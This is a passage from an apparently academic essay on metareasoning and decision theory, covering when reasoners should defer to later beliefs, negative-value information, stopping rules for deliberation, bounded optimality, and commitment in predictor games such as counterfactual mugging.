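A reasoner shouldn't defer to its later belief in a sentence if that belief would itself make the sentence false. Take the sentence "On day 1,000, this algorithm will give this sentence a probability below one half." If the algorithm gives it a probability of one half or more on that day, the sentence is false. So, assuming that its later probability will be at least one half, the algorithm should now give the sentence a probability near zero, and a logical inductor learns to do so. The theorem about self-trust allows for this exception by using slightly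 blurred thresholds instead of exact ones.

All these results hold only in the limit. The sign $\approx$ means that the gap between the two sides shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, but the theorem gives no rate. A logical inductor could misjudge its later beliefs on the first million statements and still satisfy the theorem. So on any given day, there is no guarantee that its estimate for a particular statement matches what it should expect to conclude later. The algorithm is also much too slow for practical use. It shows that a reasoner can learn to trust its later thinking without logical omniscience, but not that any working system has done so.

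### The argument for deferring

Suppose a reasoner can choose an action now or leave the choice to its later self. Let $N(a)$ be the expected utility of doing $a$ now, and let $L(a)$ be the expected utility that the later self will assign to $a$ after more thought. The later self will choose whichever action it ranks first, and will think that action at least as good as any other. So for every action $a$,

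$$\max_b L(b) \geq L(a).$$

The present self doesn't know these numbers, but it can take its expectation of both sides. Since the result holds for every $a$, it holds for the one with the highest expectation:

$$E\big[\max_b L(b)\big] \geq \max_a E\big[L(a)\big].$$

If present estimates equal expected later ones, $E[L(a)] = N(a)$, and therefore

$$E\big[\max_b L(b)\big] \geq \max_a N(a).$$

By this argument, leaving the choice to the later self is at least as good as making the best choice now. A logical inductor choosing from a small enough set of actions accepts the argument in the limit, provided the argument's last step is sound in that inductor's situation.

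That step has the weakest assumption. It needs only $N(a) \leq E[L(a)]$, which means that doing $a$ now is worth no more than the later self would, on average, expect it to be worth after waiting. This can fail because of the delay itself, as it does for the patient who can't breathe, or because of how other people respond to it. For the two drivers approaching a one-lane bridge, suppose that if the first drives on at once, the second sees this and stops, so going first is worth 10. If the first waits to think, the second sets off, and going first would then cause a collision and be worth −50. Waiting makes going first a worse option, even if the first driver's later estimate of its value is perfectly accurate.

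The assumption can also fail when later mistakes are predictable. Ulysses knows that after hearing the song he will undervalue steering clear of the rocks. The left side of the inequality is also misleading in his case, because it measures his later self's choice by that self's own standards. He can expect his later self to be delighted with its choice, but that gives him no reason to leave the choice to it.

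Even if every step is sound, the argument can't justify thinking forever. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information and can delay its decision for any finite time. At each stage, the theorem implies that the agent should wait a little longer, so if it always follows the theorem, it never acts. The theorem compares choosing now with choosing later, but this agent never chooses. A reasoner has to evaluate its whole plan for thinking, including how the plan ends, even if each step is free.

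### Doubting that one will reason well

Ulysses knows that he will be misled, but Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that even the possibility of reasoning badly can make free information harmful. In Neth's example, a fair coin will be tossed twice, and Ann may bet on either side for the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong. She may also watch the first toss before deciding whether to bet. Ann knows the tosses are independent, so watching the first can't help her predict the second. But she gives a small probability $\varepsilon$ to seeing heads, committing the gambler's fallacy, becoming 90% sure of tails and betting on it. By her present beliefs, that bet loses 50 cents on average, so watching the first toss has an expected cost of $\varepsilon/2$ dollars.

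In a second example the first toss is useful. The coin has an unknown bias, and Ann thinks that whichever side comes up first has a ⅔ chance of coming up again. She can make a modest bet that wins or loses $1, or a rash one that wins $2 or loses $10. If she watches and reasons well, she makes the modest bet on the side she has just seen, which is worth 33 cents on average. If she becomes overconfident, she makes the rash bet, which loses $2 on average. (Neth has the overconfident Ann at 90%, but at that figure the two bets are exactly level, so she needs to be slightly surer than that.) Watching is then worth

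$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1-\varepsilon) - 2\varepsilon,$$

which is negative when $\varepsilon$ is more than 1/7.

Free information can have negative value for Ann even if she never makes either mistake, as long as she can't rule out making one. Neth argues that nobody should rule this out, since how one will update in future is an empirical matter. People have strokes and well-known biases, and any physical system, including an AI, can malfunction. Neth proves that for anyone with such a doubt, however small, there is a possible choice where free information has negative value, as long as the mistakes are unrelated to which action is really best. The result matters for a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues of how to make AI agents always defer to humans, which, Neth notes, relies on information never having negative value.

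But the theorem proves only that such choices exist, not that they are common. In the second example, a 5% chance of overconfidence lowers the value of watching from 33 cents to about 22, so Ann should still watch. General doubt about one's reasoning is a weak reason to stop. A reasoner needs some idea of how often it goes wrong on similar problems and how much harm its mistakes would do.

### Inexact looking and unusual preferences

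Someone who updates perfectly can still be better off not looking if they can't tell exactly what they have learned. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. A glance shows where the hand is to within one position on either side. If the hand is at 53, the observer can narrow it down to 52, 53 or 54, all equally likely. Two of these are even, so the observer becomes 67% confident that the position is even, when it is odd. Wherever the hand is, a glance makes the observer 67% confident of the wrong answer. If a ticket on ODD or EVEN costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it is right, an observer who looks will always buy the losing ticket, while one who doesn't look is 50% confident in each and buys neither.

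The observer could seemingly avoid this problem by reasoning that, if positions 52, 53 and 54 are left, the hand must be at 53. But that requires knowing exactly which positions the glance has left open, and Ahmed and Salow doubt that the observer can learn this from a glance. They don't claim to have settled the matter, only that Good's theorem depends on a disputed view of perception. A reasoner that can't tell exactly which possibilities its thinking has excluded might have the same problem.

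They suggest a safer rule: an agent should make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up. For example, an observer might have a machine that reads the clock hand exactly and buys the matching ticket. Using the machine can't be worse than choosing without it, because the observer can always set it to ignore the reading. Looking is useful only when it lets the observer's action depend on the answer in this way, and looking at the unmarked clock doesn't do that.

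Free information can also be unwelcome to people who don't maximise expected utility. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Suppose a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 decides the outcome, and the two options in each pair pay the same for tickets above 11. Someone with these preferences can first learn whether the number is above 11. If it isn't, both pairs become a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. The person must then choose the same way in both, so one of the choices will go against what they prefer today. People with such preferences will therefore sometimes prefer not to have the information. Ahmed and Salow don't say whether these preferences are rational.

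Imprecise beliefs cause a related problem. Suppose a reasoner can pay 40p for a ticket that returns £1 if a fair coin, already tossed but still covered, shows heads. The ticket has an expected profit of 10p. The reasoner is also considering a conjecture, and will say only that its probability is between 10% and 90%. It can now learn, for free, whether the coin and the conjecture match, meaning heads and true or tails and false. If they match, heads is as likely as the conjecture is to be true. If they don't, heads is as likely as the conjecture is to be false. In both cases, the probability of heads is now between 10% and 90%. A cautious reasoner that judges every bet by its worst case would then expect to lose 30p on the ticket, so it would decline the ticket and give up the 10p expected profit whichever answer it got.

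*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for handling them. Bradley and Steele favour theories that allow an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that sometimes require the agent to avoid it. The economists Sarah Auster, Yeon-Koo Che and Konrad Mierendorff studied how long a cautious reasoner with imprecise beliefs keeps gathering information when it has to pay for it. Compared with a reasoner with precise beliefs, it tends to gather too much when it is moderately uncertain. When it is very uncertain, it may stop hastily to prevent its later self from going on too long.

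### When the choice is itself evidence

In *Newcomb's problem*, a good predictor of people's choices has set out two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The player can take the opaque box or both. *Evidential decision theory* scores an action by how well things are likely to turn out given that the agent does it. Taking only the opaque box is good evidence that the million is there, so the theory recommends it. *Causal decision theory* scores an action by what it would bring about. The contents are already fixed, so the theory recommends taking both boxes for the extra $1,000.

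Skyrms adds a free look inside the opaque box, and the predictor is just as accurate for people who accept. An evidential reasoner can foresee that it will take both boxes whatever it sees, because once it knows the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them. But being someone who takes both boxes is evidence that the million isn't there. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the reasoner expects $900,000 from taking only the opaque box without looking and $101,000 from looking, so it refuses to look. It would have the same reason not to calculate the contents, if that were possible.

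The causal reasoner doesn't have this worry, because looking can't change what is in the box. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds for the main versions of causal decision theory, as long as the information is about the state of the world and doesn't change what each action would do in that state. This favours the causal theory for anyone who thinks free information should be welcome, though causal reasoners have their own difficulty with thinking longer.

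### Death in Damascus

In a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced into decision theory, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death will go to the city written in an appointment book, which is based on very accurate predictions of where people will be. If the man leans towards staying, that is evidence that Death will be in Damascus, so Aleppo looks better. The same reasoning applies if he leans towards Aleppo, so whichever city he chooses, his decision gives him a reason to reverse it.

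Skyrms has a version with money. A demon predicts which of two boxes the reasoner will take and puts money under the other one, $1,000 if that is A and $1,100 if it is B. Suppose for simplicity that the demon is always right, and let $p$ be the reasoner's probability that it will take A. Then

$$EU(A) = 1000(1-p), \qquad EU(B) = 1100\,p.$$

At $p = 0.5$, A is worth $500 and B is worth $550, so the reasoner leans towards B. Once that leaning has lowered $p$ to 0.3, A is worth $700 and B is worth $330. The two are equal at $p = 10/21$, or about 0.48, where each is worth about $524.

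A reasoner that became certain it would take whichever action currently ranked first would switch between the boxes forever. Skyrms points out that this breaks the rules for trusting later beliefs, because a reasoner that thinks it may change its mind isn't yet certain what it will do. It should become only somewhat more confident that it will take the option that looks better, then compare the options again. In simple models, a reasoner that does this converges on a balance point, here $p = 10/21$, where neither option looks better. If allowed to randomise, it can take A with that probability.

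But suppose the demon will boil the reasoner in oil for randomising. The reasoner might then never manage to choose. Skyrms answers that Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because the alternative to deciding now is a process that may end without a decision. If there is any chance of that, causal decision theory can recommend choosing at once. Another solution is to set a time limit, after which a reasoner that is still undecided chooses at random, weighted by how far it leans towards each option. This works only if the reasoner is free to randomise.

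The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce developed this approach further. Both hold that deliberation can properly end in a set of probabilities for the options instead of a single choice, and that the agent may then regret whichever option it takes. Arntzenius counts this regret against the option, but Joyce doesn't. Joyce thinks an agent should take account of everything its deliberation reveals before it acts, but once deliberation settles on these probabilities, the options are equally good by the agent's own estimate and it may pick either. Joyce's answer is more useful to a reasoner that has to act, because it would regret either option and so the regret can't help it choose.

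A reasoner would be making a mistake if it insisted on an option that still looks best when it is about to take it. Skyrms shows this with three shells and a very good predictor. If the predictor predicts shell 1, it puts 10 cents there and nothing elsewhere. If it predicts shell 2, it puts $10 there and $100 under shell 3. If it predicts shell 3, it puts $20 there and $200 under shell 2. A reasoner about to take shell 2 would therefore rather take shell 3, and vice versa. Only shell 1 gives no cause for regret, but it holds just 10 cents, while taking shell 2 and regretting it is worth at least $10.

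### Stopping when the estimate no longer moves

The balance point in the demon's game is an uncertain state that further thought wouldn't change. Someone can be 50% confident that a coin will land heads and 50% confident that it will rain tomorrow, but expect a forecast to change only the rain estimate. The coin estimate is more *resilient*, meaning that they expect it to change less. Lewis proposes a general rule that a reasoner should stop thinking and act when its best guess is resilient enough, rather than when it is certain enough. Someone who requires 90% confidence but stays at 60% however long they think will never decide.

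Lewis's example is someone who is 60% confident that they should go to medical school. They expect a year of reflection to move this figure by about 20 points, with roughly a 30% chance that they would decide against going. After the year, they are 58% confident and expect another year to move the figure by only 5 points, with a 6% chance of a reversal. They are less confident than before, but they should stop deliberating and go.

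The case for stopping is even stronger than those chances suggest. Suppose only a correct choice matters. On Lewis's figures, the first year raises the probability of choosing correctly from 60% to about 69%, and a second year would add about a quarter of a percentage point. The chance of a reversal is five times smaller in the second year, but the benefit is about 35 times smaller, because the few remaining reversals would mostly be between options that had become nearly equal.

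The rule is a sound way to estimate the value of more thinking, and it explains why a reasoner can be right to act while very unsure. But resilience still has to be weighed against the stakes, as Lewis accepts. A quarter of a percentage point may matter a great deal if a wrong choice would be a catastrophe and waiting would do little harm. Resilience also indicates only whether more thinking of the same kind is likely to change an estimate, so a resilient estimate can still be wrong. If a reasoner keeps going over the same argument, its estimate will stop moving, although a different argument might change it at once. Ulysses, once he has heard the song, may be completely sure that the rocks are safe.

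Lewis suggests judging how resilient one's confidence is by how much it has moved during earlier rounds of thinking and whether the swings are getting smaller. The hardest case is someone whose confidence is 70% one morning, 40% that evening and 55% the next week, with no sign of settling. Lewis advises deciding once the swings have stopped shrinking, because a later guess will probably differ from the present one but is unlikely to be better.

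The martingale property also limits how much a reasoner should expect its confidence to swing. If it starts at 50% and satisfies reflection throughout, the squares of all its revisions add up, on average, to at most 0.25. A swing of 30 points contributes 0.09, so the reasoner should expect fewer than three swings of that size, however long it thinks. One that has already had thirty is almost certainly overreacting to each new argument, and it shouldn't simply act on whatever it believes when it stops. If it needs 60% confidence to act, the morning's 70% is high enough, but the average of the three estimates is probably a better guide, and at 55% it is too low.

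## How can a reasoner decide how long to think without an endless regress?

Deciding whether to think longer is itself thinking, and it takes time. A chess program might spend five seconds estimating the value of another minute of search. But it could first have calculated whether that estimate was worth five seconds, and before that, whether this calculation was worth doing. A reasoner that had to settle every such question before acting would never act, because each question raises another.

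People do stop deliberating at some point. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, the philosopher Hanti Lin (2014) sees the problem as explaining what makes it rational to stop there.

### Paying to find out what thinking costs

*How to Decide How to Decide How to*, by the economist Barton Lipman (1991), describes an agent that can take either $100 or a sum given by a complicated function. In one version, the sum is zero if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number, so its uncertainty is purely logical.

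Suppose the agent thinks the number is as likely to be prime as not. Both options are then worth $100 on average. If it could test the number first, it would get $200 half the time and take the $100 otherwise, which averages $150. The test is therefore worth up to $50. A computing service offers to run it for a price that the agent thinks is equally likely to be $5 or $80. Ordering the test without knowing the price gains $7.50 on average. An agent that knew the price would order only at $5, for an average gain of $22.50, so finding out the price is worth up to $15. But finding out the price also takes time, and the agent may not know how much.

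Economists often model limited agents by assuming that they choose the best decision procedure, taking into account the time and effort it requires. Lipman objects that if the best action is too hard for the agent to find, there is no clear reason to assume it can find the best procedure. Assuming that it uses the best procedure for choosing procedures raises the same problem again.

The stakes can't grow as the levels go up, though, because the agent can always decline to think. Knowing the price of a test is never worth more than the test would be worth if it were free. In this example the stakes fall from $50 to $15 in one step. A reasoner with a rough upper limit on a question's value can therefore skip the question when asking it would cost more than that. This is a good practical reason to stop after a level or two, but the limit usually has to come from experience with similar problems.

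### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman's own answer is more abstract. Start with the agent's possible actions, and add every way of computing something before acting. The agent may be unsure about these new options too. It may not know, for example, whether its calculator can handle the number. So add every way of reducing that uncertainty, such as buying a book of algorithms, and repeat. Lipman asks whether this process ever reaches a set of options $O$ that is complete, in the sense that

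$$O = D(U(O)).$$

Here $U(O)$ is the agent's uncertainty about the options in $O$, and $D$ gives all the options open to an agent with that uncertainty, including every way of reducing it. Such a set is a *fixed point*, because applying $U$ and then $D$ again adds no new options.

Levels 1, 2, 3 and so on are not always enough. A procedure might run a computation that first appears at level 1, then one from level 2, then one from level 3, without end. Because this procedure draws on every numbered level, it appears at none of them. Lipman therefore adds a level after all the numbered ones, then further levels after that, which makes the sequence *transfinite*. A procedure can branch in only a limited number of ways, and Lipman also limits how many levels a single computation can draw on. So if the sequence is long enough, no procedure can draw on levels all the way to the end of the sequence.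 Every procedure has then already appeared at some earlier level, and the process has reached a fixed point.

At the fixed point, the agent's options already include every way of thinking further, and the agent takes the one that looks best to it. Economists can therefore assume without contradiction that a limited agent picks the procedure that looks best to it.

This doesn't help the agent much. Lipman proves that a complete set exists but doesn't show how to construct one, and the economist, not the agent, works through the levels. His model also allows the agent to be badly wrong about its options. If it is convinced that the test costs $5 when it costs $80, it will order the test. Someone building a machine needs a method that will usually stop at a sensible time.

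### Fixing the rule in advance

One such method is to do the metareasoning before the problem arrives. A designer can run an anytime algorithm on many old problems and record its performance profile, the curve of answer quality against time that Dean and Boddy introduced. Suppose the average quality rises as follows, and each step of thinking costs 0.06 on the same scale:

| Steps taken | Average quality | Total cost | Quality minus cost |
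|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

The best stopping point is after two steps, because the third adds 0.05 to the quality, which is less than the 0.06 penalty for taking it. The designer stores the number two, and the reasoner only has to count its steps. The reasoner has nothing to decide about its own thinking, so the regress doesn't arise while it is working.

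*Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) calls this a *fixed allocation*. It works well if the algorithm improves at about the same rate on every problem, but an average can hide large differences. Suppose the table describes a route planner that starts with a route of quality 0.5. Each step has a 50% chance of finding a route of quality 0.9, which further steps can't improve. These chances produce the averages in the table, but no single run ever has a quality of 0.7 or 0.8. A planner that always takes two steps wastes the second whenever the first has succeeded, and stops too early when both have failed.

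Hansen and Zilberstein's alternative is to check the answer during the run and decide each time whether to go on. To find the best rule for doing this, they use *dynamic programming*, which starts from the last possible decision and works backwards. Let $V(q,t)$ be the most the reasoner can expect if its answer has quality $q$ at time $t$, and let $U(q,t)$ be the value of stopping with that answer. Then

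$$V(q,t) = \max\Big\{\,U(q,t),\; \sum_{q'} P(q' \mid q)\, V(q', t+1)\Big\}.$$

This calculation assumes that the route planner has time for at most three steps, and it deducts 0.06 for each further step but nothing for steps already taken. If the planner still has the poor route after two steps, a third will bring the average quality to 0.7, or 0.64 after the deduction, which is better than stopping at 0.5. If it has the poor route after one step, another gives it an even chance of 0.9 or the 0.64 just calculated. The average is 0.77, or 0.71 after the deduction. At the start, it has an even chance of 0.9 or 0.71, which averages 0.805, or 0.745 after the deduction.

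So the best rule is to stop once the planner finds the good route and otherwise use all three steps. This rule scores 0.745, compared with 0.68 for always taking two steps. The planner gets the same average quality as a three-step run but takes only 1.75 steps on average.

Checking the answer may also take time, which Hansen and Zilberstein's method can account for. If each check lowers the score by 0.04, the planner should take one step and check. If the route is still poor, it should take the other two steps without checking again, for an average score of 0.69. If a check lowers the score by more than 0.05, the planner should go back to taking two steps without checking.

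The designer can work all this out beforehand and store it as a table, so that the reasoner only has to look up the entry for its current quality and time. Hansen and Zilberstein also prove that looking just one step ahead, without the table, is optimal if the test takes almost no time and if, once a step isn't worth the time it takes, no later step will be. The second condition holds when returns diminish steadily and each extra moment of delay does at least as much harm as the one before. It fails when an option needs two good results in a row to overtake the leader, which is also where Russell and Wefald's single-step assumption went wrong.

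The method needs a measure of quality that the reasoner can see while it is working, and often there isn't one. Hansen and Zilberstein give the example of finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. The shortest tour might be 100 miles in one problem and 250 in another, so a planner that has found a tour of 260 miles can't tell from the length alone whether that is close to the shortest. It has to estimate how much shorter the best tour might be. The stored profile may also mislead the reasoner if the new problem is unlike the old ones. Stopping rules that language models learn in training have the same problem.

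### Dividing the time

A cruder method is to limit metareasoning to a fixed share of the time, perhaps 10%. All levels of metareasoning together must fit within that share, so the regress ends. But the right share varies a lot between problems.

Suppose a job would take $T$ seconds if the reasoner started at once, and that spending $m$ seconds choosing a method shortens the work to $T/(1+m)$. The total time is

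$$m + \frac{T}{1+m},$$

which is smallest when $m = \sqrt{T} - 1$. For a 100-second job, the reasoner should spend 9 seconds choosing a method and 10 seconds using it, finishing in 19. A 10% cap would allow it less than 3 seconds to choose, and the job would take about 29. For a one-second job, on the other hand, any time spent choosing makes the total longer.

*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) derives formulas for the ideal division of time between planning a solution and carrying it out. The division depends on how planning improves the work that follows. Applying a formula takes a small, constant amount of time, so the reasoner can subtract that amount from the time available at the start and needs no further level of reasoning to control it.

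This is better than a cap if the formula is right. But someone has to find out how much planning helps with each kind of job, and a reasoner that did this for every new job would face the regress again. Horvitz and Breese's answer therefore relies on work done in advance, as a performance profile does.

### Judging the whole program

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian argue against looking for the best amount of thinking one decision at a time. A perfectly rational agent would always take the best action immediately, which no real machine can do in chess. A program guaranteed to find the best move eventually may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent that chose the ideal computations for each decision would need time to choose them, and choosing them is often harder than solving the original problem.

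They propose a standard for programs instead. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environments. In symbols,

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V$ is the average score of program $l$ across the environments $\mathbf{E}$. The score reflects everything the program does, including any time it spends deciding how long to think. If a chess program thinks so long about its use of time that it loses on the clock, it scores badly. So there is no need for a separate theory of how much metareasoning is right.

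This standard can always be met, unlike perfect rationality. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of chess programs, and at least one of them must have the highest expected score under tournament rules. That program might estimate the value of each computation or follow a few simple rules for managing its time.

Russell and Subramanian work out some simpler cases using a machine that sorts mail. It has to read the address on each letter and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three ways of reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after exactly ten seconds, the best program uses the seven-second method alone, which scores 0.7.

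The same machine with the same methods needs a different program if the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in those ten seconds and the machine scores nothing if it has no answer by then. The seven-second method is the most accurate, but it has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so it scores 0.21. The five-second method has a 50% chance and scores 0.25, as does running all three methods in order from fastest to slowest.

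The computer scientist Sanmay Das accepts bounded optimality as the right goal but points out that someone has to specify which problems the agent should expect, and that it isn't obvious how. He adds that even when the problems are known, finding the best program for them is usually intractable.

Russell and Subramanian partly address the second difficulty with a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets this standard if, on hard enough problems, running it on a machine faster by some constant factor would make it do at least as well as the best program on the original machine. For example, a reasoner that doesn't know its deadline can rerun an algorithm, doubling the time limit each time. A machine four times as fast is enough to make up for not knowing the deadline.

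There is still a regress of sorts, because the designer has to decide how long to spend looking for a good program. But the mail doesn't have to wait during that search, and a good program may go on to sort millions of letters. A month of work that saves a hundredth of a second on each letter can easily be worthwhile. This reply helps much less when an AI faces an important decision unlike any it was designed for.

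### How hard is exact metareasoning?

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015) examine what choosing exactly the right amount of thinking would require. They consider agents such as a Mars rover planning while a sandstorm approaches. At each moment the agent either takes the action specified by its current plan or waits and improves the plan. The best choice depends on both the state of the world and the state of the planning program, so they combine the two into one larger decision problem.

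Lin and colleagues prove that this larger problem is at most polynomially harder than the original. Roughly, if the planner needs $n$ steps to solve the original problem, solving the larger one takes no more than some fixed power of $n$. They still conclude that exact metareasoning is "utterly impractical", although computer scientists usually regard such an increase as mild. Exact metareasoning takes appreciably longer than solving the original problem, so the agent would need to decide how much time to give it, and the regress would start again. Setting up the larger problem may also require running the planner to the end, leaving nothing to decide. And the agent would have to know beforehand how each step of planning would change its plan.

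They therefore tried an approximation based on the single-step assumption, in which the agent estimates at every step whether one more round of planning would help. Its planner keeps an upper bound on the expected cost of each action, and these bounds fall as it plans. The agent assumes that the next fall will be no larger than the last one. Unlike Hansen and Zilberstein's table, this method requires no records of earlier problems.

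Lin and colleagues defined the *metareasoning gap* to measure how much room there was for improvement. The gap is the expected cost of following the agent's initial rule of thumb, divided by the expected cost under ideal metareasoning. Since nobody can compute the ideal in practice, they divided instead by the cost of the best plan when thinking has no cost, which gives an upper bound on the gap.

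The tests used a 100-by-100 grid where winds pushed the agent around as it tried to reach a goal in one corner.

| World | Cost of rule of thumb | Cost of best plan | Upper bound on gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random winds, varying the cost of thinking | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Random winds, varying the cost of acting | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Very expensive starting cell | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Agent drifts while thinking | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
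| Agent drifts, but can recover more easily | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

The researchers ran each method until it had reached the goal 1,000 times. With random winds, their main method beat every setting of the simpler rules they tried, which included planning for a fixed number of rounds at the start and planning with a fixed probability at each step. The simpler rules could do fairly well, but only with the right number of rounds or the right probability, which differed from world to world. In the world where thinking or acting in the starting cell was penalized about ten times as heavily as elsewhere, the main method learned to leave that cell quickly and think later.

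The method did poorly in a world where the agent drifted while thinking. Winds almost everywhere blew away from the goal, so an agent that stopped to think might end up somewhere unfamiliar, stop to think again, and drift further. Planning only at the start, for one to three rounds, was close to optimal there. In the last world, a helpful wind along the top edge gave the agent another way back, and the method did much better, even though the measured gap was smaller. The gap describes only the starting position, and an agent that drifts may later reach places where good metareasoning matters more.

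Lin and colleagues also tried looking several rounds ahead, which in theory should correct the method's short-sightedness. This made performance worse, because each prediction relied on the one before and the errors accumulated. Looking further ahead helps Hansen and Zilberstein's route planner because the planner has reliable statistics about how its answers improve. Without such statistics, a reasoner may do better by frequently repeating a short-sighted test.

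### How often to reconsider a plan

A reasoner that has stopped thinking and started to act still has to decide when to think again. In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people need settled intentions because they don't have time to keep reconsidering. Someone who has decided to take the noon train doesn't keep comparing it with driving. The decision rules out incompatible plans, such as lunch at noon, and leaves smaller questions to think about, such as how to get to the station. Bratman held that a habit of leaving such decisions alone can be rational if it serves the person well over time, even though it sometimes makes them miss a better option.

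Whether it serves them well is partly an empirical question. To study such questions, Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated robot and a simulated world, both of which an experimenter could adjust. They expected the best way of controlling the robot's thinking to depend heavily on its world.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in a simplified Tileworld. Holes appeared on a grid and later vanished, and the robot scored points by reaching them in time. A "bold" robot chose a hole and carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" one reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the robot and how long the robot took to plan, then measured what fraction of the available points it scored.

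Bold robots did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones lost time reconsidering plans that were still good. If planning takes as long as one step, a bold robot needs 11 units of time to reach a hole ten steps away, while a cautious one needs 20. Cautious robots tended to do better when the world changed quickly, because they noticed when their hole had gone and could turn towards new ones, while a bold robot kept walking to an empty square. Slower planning favoured boldness because each reconsideration took longer.

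Kinny and Georgeff also tried robots that kept to their plans but reconsidered after particular events, such as the disappearance of the target hole. This made bold robots more effective. It also fits Bratman's view that a settled intention can still be reconsidered. For example, a traveller who has decided to take the train can ignore the question of whether to drive until she learns that the train has been cancelled.

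The robots changed their plans mainly because holes appeared and vanished, so these changes were not reversals in the strict sense. When a reasoner is only thinking, no change in the world shows it that its argument contains a mistake. But it can watch for events in its own reasoning, such as two calculations that disagree, and reconsider when one occurs instead of after every step.

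## Can it pay to commit before thinking further?

The robots lost only time when they reconsidered their plans too often. A reasoner can lose much more if someone else predicts how it will choose and acts on the prediction. In that case, it may gain from a *binding commitment*, a choice that later thinking can't undo, even if that thinking would have been correct and taken no time or effort.

### A bet on a digit of pi

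A very reliable predictor proposes a game about the 87,653rd digit of pi, which it picked without regard to whether the digit is even or odd. If the digit is even, the predictor will ask the agent for $100 and give nothing in return. If the digit is odd, it will give the agent $1,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. The agent hasn't computed the digit and thinks even and odd are equally likely.

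An agent that is going to pay when asked can expect

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1000 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 = 450$$

dollars. An agent that is going to refuse can expect nothing. So before it computes the digit, the agent should want to be one that pays, and a device that forced it to pay would be worth up to $450.

Suppose the agent has no such device, computes the digit and finds that it is even. Paying now loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so an agent that acts on its present beliefs refuses. This is a reversal in the strict sense, since only a calculation has changed the ranking. The predictor can foresee this reversal, so the same agent would have received nothing if the digit had been odd. The agent's readiness to act on the calculation has lowered its expected winnings from $450 to zero. Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because the predictor's payment depends on what the agent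 would do with the answer.

To get the $450 on average, the agent has to be willing to pay the $100 when it knows the digit is even, so it is in the losing case. Leaving the digit uncomputed isn't enough, because the agent can infer from the request for money that the digit is even. An updateless agent is willing to pay because it follows the policy that looked best when it thought odd and even were equally likely.

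Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, introduced this game with a prize of $10,000. It is a variant of *counterfactual mugging* that replaces the predictor's coin toss with a digit. With a prize of $1,000 and two equally likely cases, paying is the better policy if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. With the same prize and a perfect predictor, paying is better if the agent's credence that the digit is even is below 10/11, or about 91%.

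### What would the agent do if the digit were different?

Unlike a coin toss, which could have landed the other way, an odd digit of pi could never have been even. So if the digit is odd, it is unclear what the predictor has to work out. It can't simply run the agent's program, because a program that checks the digit will find that it is odd.

In Nesov's answer, the predictor edits the agent's program. It finds the calculation that returns "odd", replaces the result with "even", and runs the rest. If the program contains the rule "when the digit is even, refuse", the edited version refuses, and the agent gets no reward.

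A reader of Nesov's post asked what the predictor should do if the game depends on whether 1 is even. No single calculation in the agent's program produces that fact, so the result would depend on where the predictor edited the program. The reader concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if 1 were even, and that the same is true for the digit of pi. But there is an objective answer to what the agent would do if it were *told* that the digit was even, because the predictor can run the program on that message. The game is then well defined, although an agent that calculates the digit itself may not believe the message.

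The editing also gives the agent a reason to pay that doesn't depend on being updateless. When its calculation returns "even", either the digit is even, or it is odd and the agent is the edited copy inside the predictor. If the agent thinks these are equally likely, paying has a 50% chance of losing $100 and a 50% chance of earning the original agent $1,000. This reason applies only if the predictor runs such copies and the agent cares about the original's winnings.

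*Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, is closely related to updateless reasoning and has a similar gap. An agent using it asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output. A different output is mathematically impossible when the procedure and input are fixed, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under that supposition. Schwarz suggests that the agent instead suppose it is the kind of agent who chooses A, which is an ordinary possibility because such agents could exist.

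### Writing a program that will know more

The case for paying is stronger when one agent builds another. Suppose an AI that can't compute the digit has to write a program that will play the game with as much computing power as it needs, and the AI keeps the winnings. The AI only has to decide whether the program pays when asked. For the AI, writing a program that pays is a bet that wins $1,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI is willing to bet on unknown digits at all, it should write that program.

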